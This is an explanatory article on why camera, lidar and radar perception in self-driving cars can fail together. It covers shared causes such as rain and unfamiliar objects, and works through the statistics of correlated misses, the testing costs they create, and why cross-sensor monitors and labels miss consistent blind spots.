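# Shared causes of sensor failure in self-driving cars: bad weather, unfamiliar objects and correlated errors

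## How self-driving cars sense the road and how sensing fails

A self-driving car steers, accelerates and brakes without continuous human control. Its *perception* consists of sensors, chiefly cameras, lidar and radar, and the software that turns their signals into a list of objects and the free space between them. Many developers fit several kinds of sensor so that one can make up for another's mistake. This protection fails if the sensors, or the software behind them, go wrong at the same time for the same reason. Heavy rain, a bent mounting bracket or an object missing from the training data can cause such shared failures.

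### What each sensor measures

Each pixel in a camera records how much light reaches it during an exposure. Together the pixels form a dense colour image, which the camera captures 20 to 60 times a second, according to *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles*, a review from June 2026. Of the three sensors, only the camera can tell a red light from a green one. A single camera does not measure distance, so software has to estimate it from cues such as an object's apparent size. Cameras can also misread LED traffic signals, which flicker too fast for the human eye to see. A short exposure can fall in the dark phase of the flicker, making a lit signal look unlit. For this reason, *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats flicker suppression as a safety feature rather than a cosmetic one.

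Lidar ("light detection and ranging") sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. The distance to an object is R = cτ/2, where c is the speed of light and τ is the round-trip time. An echo from a pedestrian 40 metres away takes about a quarter of a microsecond. According to *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles* (Viktor and Kiss, 2026), a scanning lidar measures millions of points a second, which form a three-dimensional "point cloud" with centimetre accuracy. Lidar emits its own light, so it works at night, but it doesn't record colour. Its points also become sparser with distance, so a person far away may appear as only a handful of them.

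Radar works similarly but uses radio waves, usually at 76 to 81 gigahertz. Comparing the outgoing wave with its echo gives the distance to an object, and the Doppler shift, the change in frequency caused by motion, gives the speed at which the object approaches or recedes. Neither a camera nor an ordinary pulsed lidar measures speed directly. Radar also works better than either in darkness and bad weather, but it is less precise about direction. A good recent model can separate objects about one degree apart, or 1.75 metres at a distance of 100 metres, so two people walking side by side that far away can merge into one echo.

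Because the three sensors do different jobs, the other two cannot always take over when one fails. *Sensor-Driven World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, a survey from September 2026, describes what the sensors supply (meaning, geometry and motion) as complementary "rather than redundant". If low sun blinds the camera at a junction, lidar and radar still detect the cars there, but neither can detect the colour of the traffic light.

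### One pedestrian, from raw signal to brakes

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The camera records a patch of pixels that differs from the road behind it. Some laser pulses return from a surface above the road. The radar receives a weak echo, but a person crossing at a right angle has almost no speed along the radar's line of sight, so their speed reading resembles that of a lamp post. Software has to infer from these signals that a pedestrian is there. It also has to infer most of the other information the car needs for driving, including the outlines of objects and what a person is about to do.

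The inference starts with detection. A neural network, a program trained on examples instead of hand-written rules, marks a region as containing an object. Classification then assigns the object a type, such as person or litter bin, which matters because different types move differently. Tracking links detections from successive moments into one path and estimates the object's position and speed, each with a margin of uncertainty. *A Review of Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, from October 2025, describes radar as valuable for tracking because its readings stay coherent over time. A prediction module forecasts where the person will be over the next few seconds, a planner chooses a path and speed that keep the car clear of them, and a controller applies the brakes.

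Self-driving cars combine the data from their sensors in a step that engineers call *fusion*. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detection software, and the car merges the resulting lists of objects. In early fusion, one network receives the raw or lightly processed data from all the sensors. Mobility Engineering Tech's *From Redundancy to Resilience* reports a move towards earlier fusion as on-board computers become more powerful, partly because it reduces the need for duplicate hardware. Early fusion can also help the car detect objects, because a faint patch of pixels and three stray laser points may mean little separately but indicate a pedestrian together. However, a mistake in the shared network affects the data of every sensor at once, whereas late fusion at least leaves separate lists to compare.

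Even with late fusion, the detectors for different sensors have much in common. Their networks learn from labels that people attach to recorded objects to identify them. If a developer labels the camera images once and reuses those labels for the lidar network, any object the annotators missed is unlabeled in both networks' training data. The detectors may also run on the same computer and use the same software libraries.

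The sensors also need a common clock and a common calibration, meaning an exact record of where each sensor sits and which way it points. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* reports that at 30 metres per second, a timing error of 10 milliseconds displaces an object by 0.3 metres, and that an error of one degree between camera and lidar displaces it sideways by 1.75 metres at a range of 100 metres. The same one-degree error displaces the pedestrian at 40 metres by 0.7 metres, which may be enough to attach the camera's "pedestrian" label to laser points from a parked car. The survey describes how, after such an error, the tracker outputs a position with too small a margin of error, the predictor passes on the false precision, and the planner accepts an unsafe gap, all without any component reporting a fault.

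### Kinds of error

A *random error* varies by chance from one measurement to the next. A lidar may place the same kerb at 20.02 metres, then at 19.97, then at 20.01, and software can reduce this error by combining many readings. A *blind spot* here means a systematic error, in which perception fails every time the same object or condition appears. If a network does not recognise an overturned lorry, taking more pictures of it will not help. Glare and fog fall between the two because they come and go, but while they last, their effects are much closer to a blind spot than to random error.

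Perception errors also divide into misses and phantoms. A *miss*, or false negative, is a real object that the perception system fails to detect, such as a pedestrian in dark clothing at night. A *phantom*, or false positive, is an object that the system reports when nothing is there. For example, radar waves that bounce off a guard rail can make a vehicle seem to be in an empty lane, and the car brakes for it.

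*Redundancy* means having more than one way to do a task, so that the task still gets done when one way fails. For example, if the camera fails to detect a pedestrian in low sun, the lidar still returns points from the person's body, and the car stops. Engineers call a chain of sensors and software a *channel* if it can produce its own full picture of the surroundings. Redundancy helps to the extent that failures are independent. A *shared cause*, which engineers call a "common cause", is one condition or flaw that makes two or more sensors, networks or vehicles fail together, as when a lorry throws slush over a camera lens and a lidar window at the same time. Shared causes produce *correlated errors*, which occur together more often than independent errors would.

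Developers also restrict a car to the roads, weather and speeds they designed it for. These are its *operating limits*, or "operational design domain". A robotaxi, for example, might drive only on mapped city streets, below 70 km/h and never in snow. Such limits keep the car away from known shared causes of sensor failure, provided it detects when conditions change. It does this with *degradation detection*, software that judges whether the sensors still work well enough to drive, for instance when ice covers one of them.

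### When something breaks, and when nothing does

Safety engineers divide these failures between two standards from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, such as a fading laser diode or a programming error that crashes a sensor's software. It is based on the assumption that the car would be safe if everything worked as its makers intended. But a car that has to interpret its surroundings can be unsafe even when nothing has malfunctioned. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) gives the example of a working sensor that cannot detect an obstacle in certain lighting.

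*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), also known as ISO 21448 or SOTIF, covers cases where nothing breaks but the design is not good enough for the situation. It excludes the faults that ISO 26262 covers. ISO (2022) calls such a weakness a *functional insufficiency* and distinguishes two kinds. The specification may have a gap, such as an uncommon road sign that nobody listed and the system cannot process, or performance may fall short, for example because a sensor's range is limited. The weakness stays dormant until a specific condition of the driving scenario, called a *triggering condition*, activates it. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The inaccurate perception is the functional insufficiency, and the circumstances that lead to the mistake are the triggering condition.

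In these terms fog is a triggering condition, not a fault. The distinction matters for redundancy because all the sensors on a car are exposed to the same fog, whereas two laser diodes rarely burn out at the same time. ISO uses the term "multiple-point functional insufficiency" for weaknesses that cause harm only in combination. For example, a camera that fails in glare is dangerous only if the other sensors fail to compensate. *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025) reproduces a passage of the standard that lets developers lower their validation targets for such weaknesses, such as the number of hours a car must drive without hazardous behaviour. The reduction is "subject to independence considerations", so it depends on the weaknesses being independent, which they are not when they share a cause.

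The boundary between the standards is not clear-cut. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be read as systematic faults, but keeps them separate because they call for different countermeasures. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that developers then have to keep two frameworks consistent, and that ISO 21448 suggests breaking a risk limit for the whole vehicle down into performance figures for components without clearly explaining how. The second objection is more serious for shared causes, because separate failure rates for the camera and the lidar do not show how often both fail together. ISO lists the standard as due for revision.

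### Where the faults start

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) reviews the literature on cameras, lidar and radar and sorts faults by origin into five categories. Its broad definition of "fault" includes bad weather. The last column below is an addition to the paper's scheme and describes how each category could affect several sensors.

| Category | Example | Standard | Route to several sensors |
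|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Dead pixels, a fading laser diode | ISO 26262 | A part in common, such as a power supply |
| Environmental | Glare, fog, dirt on a lidar window | ISO 21448 | The same weather or dirt, with unequal effects |
| Calibration | A sensor that vibration has shifted | Mainly ISO 26262 | Misalignment between sensors that each work |
| Software inside the sensor | Wrong time stamps, lost data | ISO 26262 | A common clock, driver or data link |
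| Combined ("synergistic") | A cracked lens that lets in moisture | Both | Any of the routes above |

Fusion software often assumes that sensors degrade independently. Possenti and colleagues find this reasonable for an isolated environmental disturbance, such as sunlight that blinds a camera while the radar keeps measuring range. They find it doubtful for software faults, calibration faults and combined faults. Software faults corrupt or delay data before fusion begins. Calibration faults misalign the sensors' data while each sensor still appears to work normally. Combined faults can resemble ordinary clutter, and detectors built for single faults may miss them.

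That claim depends on the faults being "isolated". The same review lists raindrops on camera lenses, ice on lidar windows and deposits on radar covers, and one winter storm can cause all three. Environmental faults therefore also count as shared causes, even if radar usually suffers least. The review marks some other faults as affecting all sensors, including misalignment, wrong time stamps and crashed software drivers. For a crashed driver, this means that any of the three sensor types can have the fault, but they won't necessarily all have it at once. A crash in the lidar's driver leaves the camera running unless both depend on the same program. Whether a given fault is a shared cause therefore depends on how the particular car is built.

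The taxonomy also doesn't establish how often these faults occur. Possenti and colleagues derived the combined faults by pairing single faults, not by observing combinations on the road. Their software toolkit adds artificial faults to real recordings. It has 94 routines (41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar) but processes the three data streams independently, so anyone testing a shared cause has to coordinate the faults across the streams.

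The five categories leave out a large source of trouble, which is errors by the AI that interprets the sensors' signals. Possenti and colleagues explicitly exclude these errors, and the software category covers only software inside the sensor. Training data can be a shared cause of such errors. Viktor and Kiss report that dense fog, snowfall and long tunnels are rare in training data, that most current data sets come from Western roads, and that networks with limited data may fail to recognise unusual objects. An *unfamiliar object* is one of a kind that is absent from the training data or very rare in it. Researchers call such objects "out of distribution".

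Every sensor works in the case of the overturned lorry. The camera receives light from it, the lidar receives laser pulses reflected from its roof, and the radar receives an echo. But if the training data for the camera and lidar networks contained no such shape, both networks may fail to detect the lorry, and so may the networks in every other car with the same software. Adding a sensor does not help if its network's training data also lacked such shapes. The laser points are still in the data, though, so a simpler program that checks only whether something solid is in the lane could act on them without identifying the lorry.

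## The mathematics of sensors that fail together

How much a second sensor protects a car depends on how often each sensor misses an object and how strongly those misses are correlated. When misses are rare, even a very weak correlation can cancel most of the second sensor's benefit.

### When both sensors miss the same object

If a car brakes when either its camera or its lidar reports an object, it fails to react only when both sensors miss the object. If each sensor misses an object with probability p and the misses are independent, both miss it with probability p². With p = 0.0001, each sensor misses one object in 10,000, and both miss the same object one time in 100 million.

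Statisticians measure the link between the misses with a correlation coefficient, ρ (the Greek letter rho). For two sensors with the same miss rate,

ρ = (P(both miss) − p²) / (p − p²)

The top of the fraction is the excess of joint misses over the number that independence predicts. The bottom is the largest possible excess, which occurs if the sensors always miss the same objects. So ρ is 0 for independent misses and 1 for identical ones. Solving for the joint misses gives

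P(both miss) = p² + ρ(p − p²) ≈ ρp + p²

The approximation holds when p is small. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) uses it to work out how much testing a self-driving car needs.

With p = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.01, ρp is one in a million, while p² is one in 100 million. Joint misses are therefore about 100 times as frequent as they would be if the sensors failed independently, even though a correlation of 0.01 would count as negligible in most fields.

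Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, explain that when errors are rare, ρ is roughly the chance that one sensor errs given that the other has. At ρ = 0.01, the lidar misses 1 of every 100 objects that the camera misses, whereas an independent lidar would miss 1 of every 10,000.

Correlation also reduces the benefit of better sensors. Cutting each sensor's miss rate tenfold cuts joint misses only tenfold if ρ stays at 0.01, compared with a hundredfold if the misses are independent. Sensors with opposite weaknesses cannot make up for this with a strongly negative ρ, because joint misses cannot fall below zero. At p = 0.0001, even two sensors that never miss the same object have a ρ of only about −0.0001.

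### Rain as a shared cause

Rain can correlate the misses of two sensors even if the sensors err independently within each kind of weather. In the following hypothetical example, it rains 5% of the time, and each sensor misses 0.1% of objects in dry weather and 10% in rain.

| | Dry | Rain | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of driving | 95% | 5% | 100% |
| Objects that each sensor misses | 0.1% | 10% | 0.595% |
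| Objects that both miss | 0.0001% | 1% | 0.05% |

An engineer who knew only the overall miss rate of 0.595% and assumed the sensors fail independently would square it and expect 0.0035% of objects to be missed by both. The true figure is about 0.05%, some 14 times as high, even though the correlation ρ is only about 0.08.

Squaring the average miss rate underestimates how often both sensors miss the same object, because a miss by one makes rain more likely. Rain accounts for 84% of each sensor's misses, so when the camera misses an object, it is probably raining, and in rain the lidar misses one object in ten. The lidar's chance of missing the same object therefore rises from 0.6% to 8.4%. Nearly all joint misses (99.8%) happen in rain. A car that never drove in rain would have a sixth as many misses per sensor but only a five-hundredth as many joint misses, so judging an operating limit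 by single-sensor miss rates can greatly understate its benefit.

When two sensors respond identically to the weather, their joint miss rate exceeds the independent prediction by the variance of the miss rate across conditions. When they respond differently, the excess is the covariance of their miss rates, which depends on whether their bad conditions coincide. If a radar misses 0.1% of objects in dry weather and 0.2% in rain, the camera and the radar both miss about 0.0011% of objects, which is 1.8 times the independent prediction instead of 14 times. If rain did not affect the radar, multiplying the two average miss rates would give the exact joint miss rate, however many objects the camera missed in rain.

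Treating all rain as one condition can also understate how often sensors fail together. Suppose the rain, which falls 5% of the time, consists of drizzle (4% of the time), in which each sensor misses 2.5% of objects, and downpours (1%), in which each misses 40%. The average miss rate in rain is still 10%, but joint misses now come to 0.16% of all objects, three times the earlier figure.

Berk and colleagues average a single sensor's error rate over sunny, rainy, snowy and cloudy weather, weighting each condition by how often it occurs, and advise developers to divide their test driving in the same proportions. This gives the right average for one sensor, but it is not enough for a pair, because two separate averages don't show whether both sensors have high error rates at the same times.

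### What correlation does to testing

Fatal accidents are too rare to count in test drives, so some developers hope to test each subsystem separately and multiply the failure rates. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate how much testing this would save, starting from German traffic in 2019, which had about one death per 250 million kilometres. In their most favourable case, a self-driving car has to be ten times as safe as human drivers, and perception is allowed to cause up to half of the remaining risk. That allows one fatal perception failure per 5 billion kilometres.

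To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher, a test has to cover about three times that distance, or 15 billion kilometres, without such a failure. If the rate were exactly at the limit, the chance of this would be e⁻³, or 5%. With one labelled camera frame for every 10 metres, the test needs 1.5 trillion frames. Even if annotators spent only five minutes on each frame and earned the German minimum wage, the labels would cost €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

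If two subsystems fail independently, the failure probability of each only has to be as low as the square root of the tolerated probability. For a tolerated probability of one in 5 billion per kilometre, that is about one in 71,000. Showing this takes about 260,000 kilometres for each subsystem, at a slightly stricter confidence level because there are two tests, and the total falls to 52 million frames. Gottschalk and colleagues regard that as no longer absolutely infeasible.

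With ρ = 0.01, the term ρp outweighs p², and each subsystem can fail at most once every 50 million kilometres. The number of frames required rises to about 37 billion, 700 times as many as for independent subsystems.

| What developers test | Tolerable failures of each subsystem | Labelled frames |
|---|---|---|
| The whole system, directly | – | 1.5 trillion |
| Two independent subsystems | One in 71,000 km | 52 million |
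| Two subsystems with ρ = 0.01 | One in 50 million km | 37 billion |

A third subsystem lowers the number of frames needed to the low millions if all three are independent, but only to about 5 billion with correlations of 0.01. The absolute figures depend on assumptions that Gottschalk and colleagues call ad hoc, such as the tenfold safety margin. Under their least favourable assumptions, the direct test needs 23,000 trillion frames, while counting injuries instead of deaths would reduce the data needed about a hundredfold. These choices affect the totals more than they affect the degree to which correlation reduces the savings.

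Measuring ρ to show that it is small enough takes about as much data as the direct test. To keep most of the benefit of independence, ρ has to be about as small as p, which is 0.000014 here. A correlation estimated from N observations has a margin of error of roughly 1/√N, so getting the margin below p takes at least 1/p² observations. Since p² is the failure rate allowed for the whole system, N is again in the billions. Even if the measured correlation is exactly zero, Gottschalk and colleagues put the requirement at about 2.7 divided by the tolerated rate, compared with 3 divided by that rate for the direct test.

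Settling for ρ = 0.01 does not reduce the driving required. To show that the lidar shares fewer than one in 100 of the camera's failures, a developer needs to record about 300 camera failures, none of which the lidar shares. If the camera fails once in 50 million kilometres, that takes 15 billion kilometres, the same distance as the direct test.

Customers' cars could supply more data than any test fleet, but nobody labels what they record. Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018), in *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* ("Validating the environment perception of highly and fully automated vehicles"), outline a method that estimates each sensor's error rate without labels by comparing the sensors with one another. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth* tests such a method on real data from five sensors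 with overlapping views. This could make single-sensor error rates much easier to estimate. Joint misses are harder, because if every sensor misses an object, the recording looks the same as one of an empty road. Any estimate of how often that happens depends on how the statistical model assumes the sensors' errors are related.

### One number for dependence

Berk and colleagues (2017) model a car with three identical lidar or radar sensors that decide by majority vote, so the system errs when at least two sensors do. In their main model, the beta-binomial, the sensors share an error probability that varies from one measurement to the next, and they err independently given that probability. This extends the rain example from two conditions to a continuous range. The average error probability p and the correlation ρ fully specify the model.

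The target is one safety-relevant error in 10 million hours. A single sensor would need 19.2 million hours of driving without an error to demonstrate this with 95% probability. Three independent sensors could each err as often as once in 20 hours and still meet the target, and 40 hours of error-free driving would be enough to show it. If the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.0001, the test takes 5,900 hours, or about eight months of non-stop driving. With the ρ of 0.08 from the rain example, the same model gives roughly 4 million hours, about a fifth of the time needed for a single sensor.

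In another calculation, each of the three sensors meets the target by itself. Raising ρ from zero to 0.00001 makes the system's error rate about 7 million times as high, but that is still only about three errors in a trillion hours. The danger arises when a developer accepts much worse sensors because they seem good enough when errors are assumed to be independent.

The study is synthetic, and its model is simple. All three sensors have the same error rate, and every pair has the same ρ, so the model cannot represent a radar that keeps working in fog while the camera and the lidar fail together. It also combines the sensors by majority vote, which is cruder than real fusion software. Berk and colleagues expect modern fusion to do better and therefore call their results conservative.

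The 2017 model also treats misses and phantoms as one kind of error. The 2018 paper by Berk and colleagues gives each its own ρ, which matters because a voting rule treats them differently. If k out of n sensors have to confirm an object, a phantom is accepted when k sensors report it, whereas a real object is missed when n − k + 1 sensors fail to report it. In a car that brakes when either of two sensors reports something, k is 1, so the car misses a real object only if both sensors miss it, but a phantom from one sensor is enough to make it brake.

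### A network of causes

Another approach is to model the causes themselves. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes how BMW did this for its Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road.

The paper begins with a simplified example that assumes the sensors fail independently. Three sensors encounter 1,000 pedestrians and miss none, one and two of them, respectively. The car brakes only if at least two sensors detect a pedestrian. The estimated chance that it fails to brake is about 1 in 90,000, and showing this by testing the complete system would take around 100 times as many encounters. If the sensors' misses had a correlation of just 0.01, the chance of failure would be about six times as high, and testing the complete system would take only about 15 times as many encounters.

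The framework therefore also covers errors that are not independent. One of its examples is a stationary object, such as a broken-down car. Radar and lidar measure different things and have no fault in common, but detection software for both sometimes struggles to separate stationary objects from the background, so the two are more likely to miss such an object together.

Engineers can represent this with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each variable has a table or formula for its probability given its direct causes, and the probability of any combination of events is the product of these entries. For the rain example,

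P(rain and both miss) = P(rain) × P(camera misses, given rain) × P(lidar misses, given rain)

which is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.05%. Adding the much smaller figure for dry weather gives the total in the table above. In the case of the broken-down car, one arrow runs from "the object is stationary" to the radar's result and another to the lidar's. ρ does not appear anywhere, because the correlation follows from the arrows.

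With this approach, developers no longer need to wait for rare joint failures on the road, because they can stage the difficult condition and record how each sensor performs. In one example from the framework, they re-enact a dangerous encounter 1,000 times on a test track, using details from fleet data. If a sensor misses 10% of objects in rain, a few hundred encounters in rain are enough to give a rough estimate of that rate. The network can also include effects outside perception, such as rain making the road slippery as well as shortening the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle. It can also use quantities such as detection distance, not just whether a sensor detected an object.

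Developers use experiments and judgement to choose the causes. They vary candidate factors, such as rain or the angle of the car ahead, and normally keep only those that clearly affect a sensor. The framework makes an exception for shared causes. A factor with a weak effect should stay in the network if it affects several redundant sensors. The mathematics supports this, since even a small ρ can account for most of the joint failure rate.

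The weakness of this approach is that leaving out an arrow means assuming independence. A network with a single variable for rain would not distinguish drizzle from a downpour. If nobody thought of overturned lorries, the network has no arrow from "overturned lorry" to the camera and lidar detectors, and the calculation treats it as a coincidence when both miss one. The software and calibration faults that Possenti and colleagues describe also need their own arrows. According to the framework, using different kinds of sensors can reduce the influence of common factors but not eliminate it. It also describes models that cover unlisted causes with a general dependence parameter, and notes that such parameters are hard to estimate from rare failures.

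### The unknown value of ρ

None of this theory gives the actual value of ρ for a camera, a lidar and a radar on the road. Gottschalk and colleagues write that correlations as low as 0.01 are "rarely found in nature", and the ones they measured between simple image-recognition networks were at least ten times as high. BMW's framework does not provide a real value either, because its examples use simplified numbers. Berk and colleagues concluded in 2017 that the problem "shifts to demonstrating a low correlation", and in 2018 they still listed the dependence between different sensor technologies among the questions not yet fully solved.

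Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on 187,544 labelled objects from road data. Both detectors missed the same 31% of the objects. If their misses were independent, the figure would be 21%. The difference corresponds to a ρ of about 0.4 overall, but ρ is only about 0.16 for objects within 10 metres. Much of the overall correlation probably comes from distance, since both detectors do badly on faraway objects. The figures cover one pair of detectors judged on single frames, without radar or a breakdown by weather, so they are weak evidence about the rare misses that cause crashes.

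ρ depends on the weather as well as the sensors, so a developer who measured it accurately in a dry city could not use the same value in a wet one. In the rain example, ρ falls from 0.08 to 0.05 if it rains 1% of the time instead of 5%. If it rains 15% of the time, ρ is still 0.08, but joint misses are three times as frequent as at 5% because each sensor's average miss rate is higher. Miss rates for each sensor in each kind of weather would transfer better, as long as the rain is equally heavy in both cities.

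## Why random noise is easier to catch than a consistent blind spot

Errors that several sensors share are harder to notice than independent errors. Engineers usually catch a perception error by repeating the measurement, comparing one sensor with another, or comparing the output with labelled data, and all three methods depend on finding a difference. Random errors produce differences because the next frame, the other sensor or the label is unlikely to be wrong in the same way. A consistent blind spot produces no difference if the frames, the sensors and the label all omit the same object.

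### Ten frames of the same object

Suppose noise hides 10% of objects in each camera frame, independently of earlier frames. Suppose also that one object in 1,000 is of a kind the detector always misses. The table gives the share of objects that the detector misses in every frame.

| Frames | Missed through noise | Missed through the blind spot | Blind spot's share of misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 1% |
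| 2 | 1% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 99% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 0.1% | Over 99.999% |

At 20 frames a second, ten frames take half a second, and a car at 50 km/h covers 7 metres in that time. By then, almost every object the detector still misses is in its blind spot. Halving the noise would nearly halve the single-frame miss rate but barely change the miss rate after ten frames. Halving the blind spot would do the opposite, so developers who rely on a single-frame benchmark can end up working on the wrong problem.

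Measured positions behave in the same way. If each reading has an independent random error with standard deviation σ and a systematic error b, the average of n readings has a mean squared error of b² + σ²/n. Averaging nine lidar readings reduces a random error of 3 centimetres to 1 centimetre, but a one-degree calibration error still shifts the measured position of a pedestrian 40 metres away by 0.7 metres.

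Requiring repeated detections also removes random phantoms. Berk and colleagues (2018) describe a common rule that counts a detection only if it recurs in several consecutive measurement cycles, such as three. If noise creates a phantom at a given spot in 1% of frames, three in a row occur one time in a million. But a radar reflection from a guard rail that lasts two seconds passes the test. The rule also delays the response to real objects. At a detection rate of 90% per frame, three detections in a row take 3.7 frames on average, compared with 1.1 frames for a single detection.

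### Errors that last several frames

Successive frames are not independent in practice. Berk and colleagues (2017) note that a poorly reflecting object, a gust of rain or a low sun can affect several measurement cycles in a row, often for a few seconds. They calculate how often errors persist by multiplying the rate of first errors by the probability that a second error follows, then by the probability of a third, and so on.

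If each miss has probability q of being followed by another, noise hides an object for ten frames with probability 0.1 × q⁹. With q = 0.5, this is 0.02%, a fifth of the blind spot's 0.1%. With q = 0.8, it is 1.3%, 13 times the blind spot's figure, even though the average run of misses lasts only five frames, or a quarter of a second. After ten frames, the blind spot therefore hides more objects than noise only if runs of misses are shorter than that on average.

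A longer wait can still distinguish noise from a blind spot. With q = 0.8, noise hides only 0.002% of objects for 40 frames, and the blind spot again accounts for nearly all the remaining misses. But 40 frames take two seconds. In that time, a car travelling at 50 km/h goes from 40 metres away from a pedestrian to 12 metres, roughly its braking distance on a dry road.

Persistent errors limit averaging too. If the errors in any two readings have a correlation of 0.25, averaging any number of readings leaves at least half the random error of a single reading. Persistent errors are also harder to measure. Berk and colleagues point out that developers need the rate of errors that last several cycles, but have less data on these than on single errors.

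### How a tracking filter treats missing detections

Cars combine frames with a tracking filter, often a version of the Kalman filter. The filter first predicts an object's present position from its last estimated position and speed, and widens the margin of error because the object may have turned or braked. It then matches new detections to the predictions and computes

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

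where K = P/(P + R), P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the measurement. If the prediction puts a pedestrian at 39.0 metres, the lidar measures 39.2 and both are equally uncertain, K is 0.5 and the new estimate is 39.1 metres.

Many trackers also calculate the probability that an object exists. Suppose a tracker is configured for a detector that reports a real object in 90% of frames and a phantom in 1%. By Bayes' rule, each detection multiplies the odds that an object is there by 0.9/0.01, or 90, and each frame without a detection multiplies them by 0.1/0.99, or about a tenth. Starting from odds of 1 to 1,000, three detections raise the odds to 729 to 1. One missed frame then lowers them to about 74 to 1, so the car keeps braking.

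The same calculation fails for an overturned lorry that the detector never recognises. Each frame without a detection divides the tracker's odds that the lorry is there by about ten, so after ten frames the odds are about 10 billion times lower. This drop is unjustified, because the detector would have reported nothing whether or not the lorry was there.

A better model would include the blind spot. If the detector misses one object in 1,000 in every frame, the odds that an object is present should never fall by more than a factor of about 1,000, however many frames pass without a detection. To set that limit, though, developers need to know how common such objects are.

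### Monitors that compare sensors

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) describes a simple monitor that compares the list of obstacles from a camera detector with the list from a lidar detector and raises an alarm if they are inconsistent. If noise makes the camera miss a pedestrian whom the lidar detects, the alarm goes off. If both detectors miss the pedestrian, the lists agree, as they would on an empty road, and there is no alarm. The paper makes the same point about two classifiers trained on similar data that give an object the same wrong label. The next section covers experiments that test how often separately trained networks share such mistakes, including confident ones.

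An alarm from one comparison does not show which sensor is wrong. The camera may have missed an obstacle, or the lidar may have reported one that wasn't there. The paper therefore combines several tests and infers the most likely faults from the pattern of results. The following table shows the patterns for a hypothetical car that compares three sensors in pairs.

| What goes wrong | Camera and lidar | Camera and radar | Lidar and radar |
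|---|---|---|---|
| Camera misses an obstacle | Differ | Differ | Agree |
| Camera and lidar both miss it | Agree | Differ | Differ |
| Radar reports a phantom | Agree | Differ | Differ |
| All three miss an obstacle | Agree | Agree | Agree |

When the camera and the lidar both miss an object, only the radar reports it. The same pattern appears when the radar reports an object that isn't there. A majority rule would treat the radar as faulty in both cases, so after a joint miss the car would discard its only correct reading. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) traces this difficulty to earlier work on computers with several processors, where faulty processors can give wrong results that are consistent with one another. In the classic model from that field, engineers can reliably identify one faulty component among three, but not two.

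Knowing how common each fault is only partly solves the problem. If radar phantoms are 100 times as common as joint misses by the camera and the lidar, a monitor that always chooses the more likely explanation will be right 99% of the time, but it will dismiss every joint miss. One diagnostic method that Possenti and colleagues review assumes the radar has no faults and uses it to check the other two sensors. This settles the disagreement correctly only if the radar is working.

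Cao and colleagues compared two detectors and found that 31% of the labelled objects appeared in only one detector's list, while about as many appeared in neither. Comparing the lists could therefore expose only half of the objects that at least one detector missed. That share was 82% within 10 metres of the car, 28% beyond 50 metres and 42% for bicycles. A monitor that reacted to every difference would also raise alarms almost constantly, since the detectors disagree about nearly a third of objects. Developers could require a disagreement to last several frames, but that would filter out only the brief ones and would not expose any objects that both detectors missed.

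### Blind spots in labels, test sets and simulators

If a person labels the overturned lorry in a recording, comparing the labels with the detectors' output will show that they all missed it. But the test set has to contain such an object. If one object in 1,000 is of the missed kind, a test with 1,000 objects has a 37% chance of containing none. Recording each object for ten frames produces 10,000 pictures without reducing that chance. Noise, by contrast, causes about 100 misses in the first 1,000 pictures.

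The labels can also have the same gap as the detector. Labelling by hand is slow, so a developer may have a large network draft the labels and people correct them. If that network does not recognise the lorry and nobody adds it, the lorry is missing from the "ground truth", the reference that engineers treat as correct. The test then counts no error when a detector misses the lorry, and counts a false detection when a better detector reports it. In the ten-frame example, a test on a million objects should reveal about 1,000 that the detector never reports, but it reveals none if the labels omit those objects.

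Random labelling errors distort the miss rate much less than systematic ones. If annotators skip 1% of objects at random, the remaining objects are still a fair sample, so the measured miss rate is correct on average. Kognic, which has a commercial interest in labelling, also treats occasional errors as less serious than systematic ones in *Ensuring Reliable Ground Truth for Safe Autonomous Driving*. Cao and colleagues' figures cover only objects that annotators labelled, so systematic omissions could distort them too.

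Simulators reproduce only the effects their developers put in. Berk and colleagues (2018) note that developers have to know in advance which effects matter and show that the simulation represents them realistically. Proving-ground tests have a similar limit, because testers vary factors they already know and can measure, such as rain or lighting, and can examine only some combinations.

Tests on public roads include unknown effects automatically, but testers still need a reference to reveal what the sensors missed. A high-quality reference lidar on the test car is exposed to the same fog as the sensors it checks. A drone offers a different viewpoint, and *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) cites work that uses drones as a reference. Someone or something that recognises the object must still label the drone's recordings.

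### Estimating reliability without labels

In the label-free method that Berk and colleagues outlined in 2018, software records whether each sensor reports an object in a given area at each moment and counts how often each combination of reports occurs. It then calculates which detection rates, phantom rates and frequency of real objects best explain the counts.

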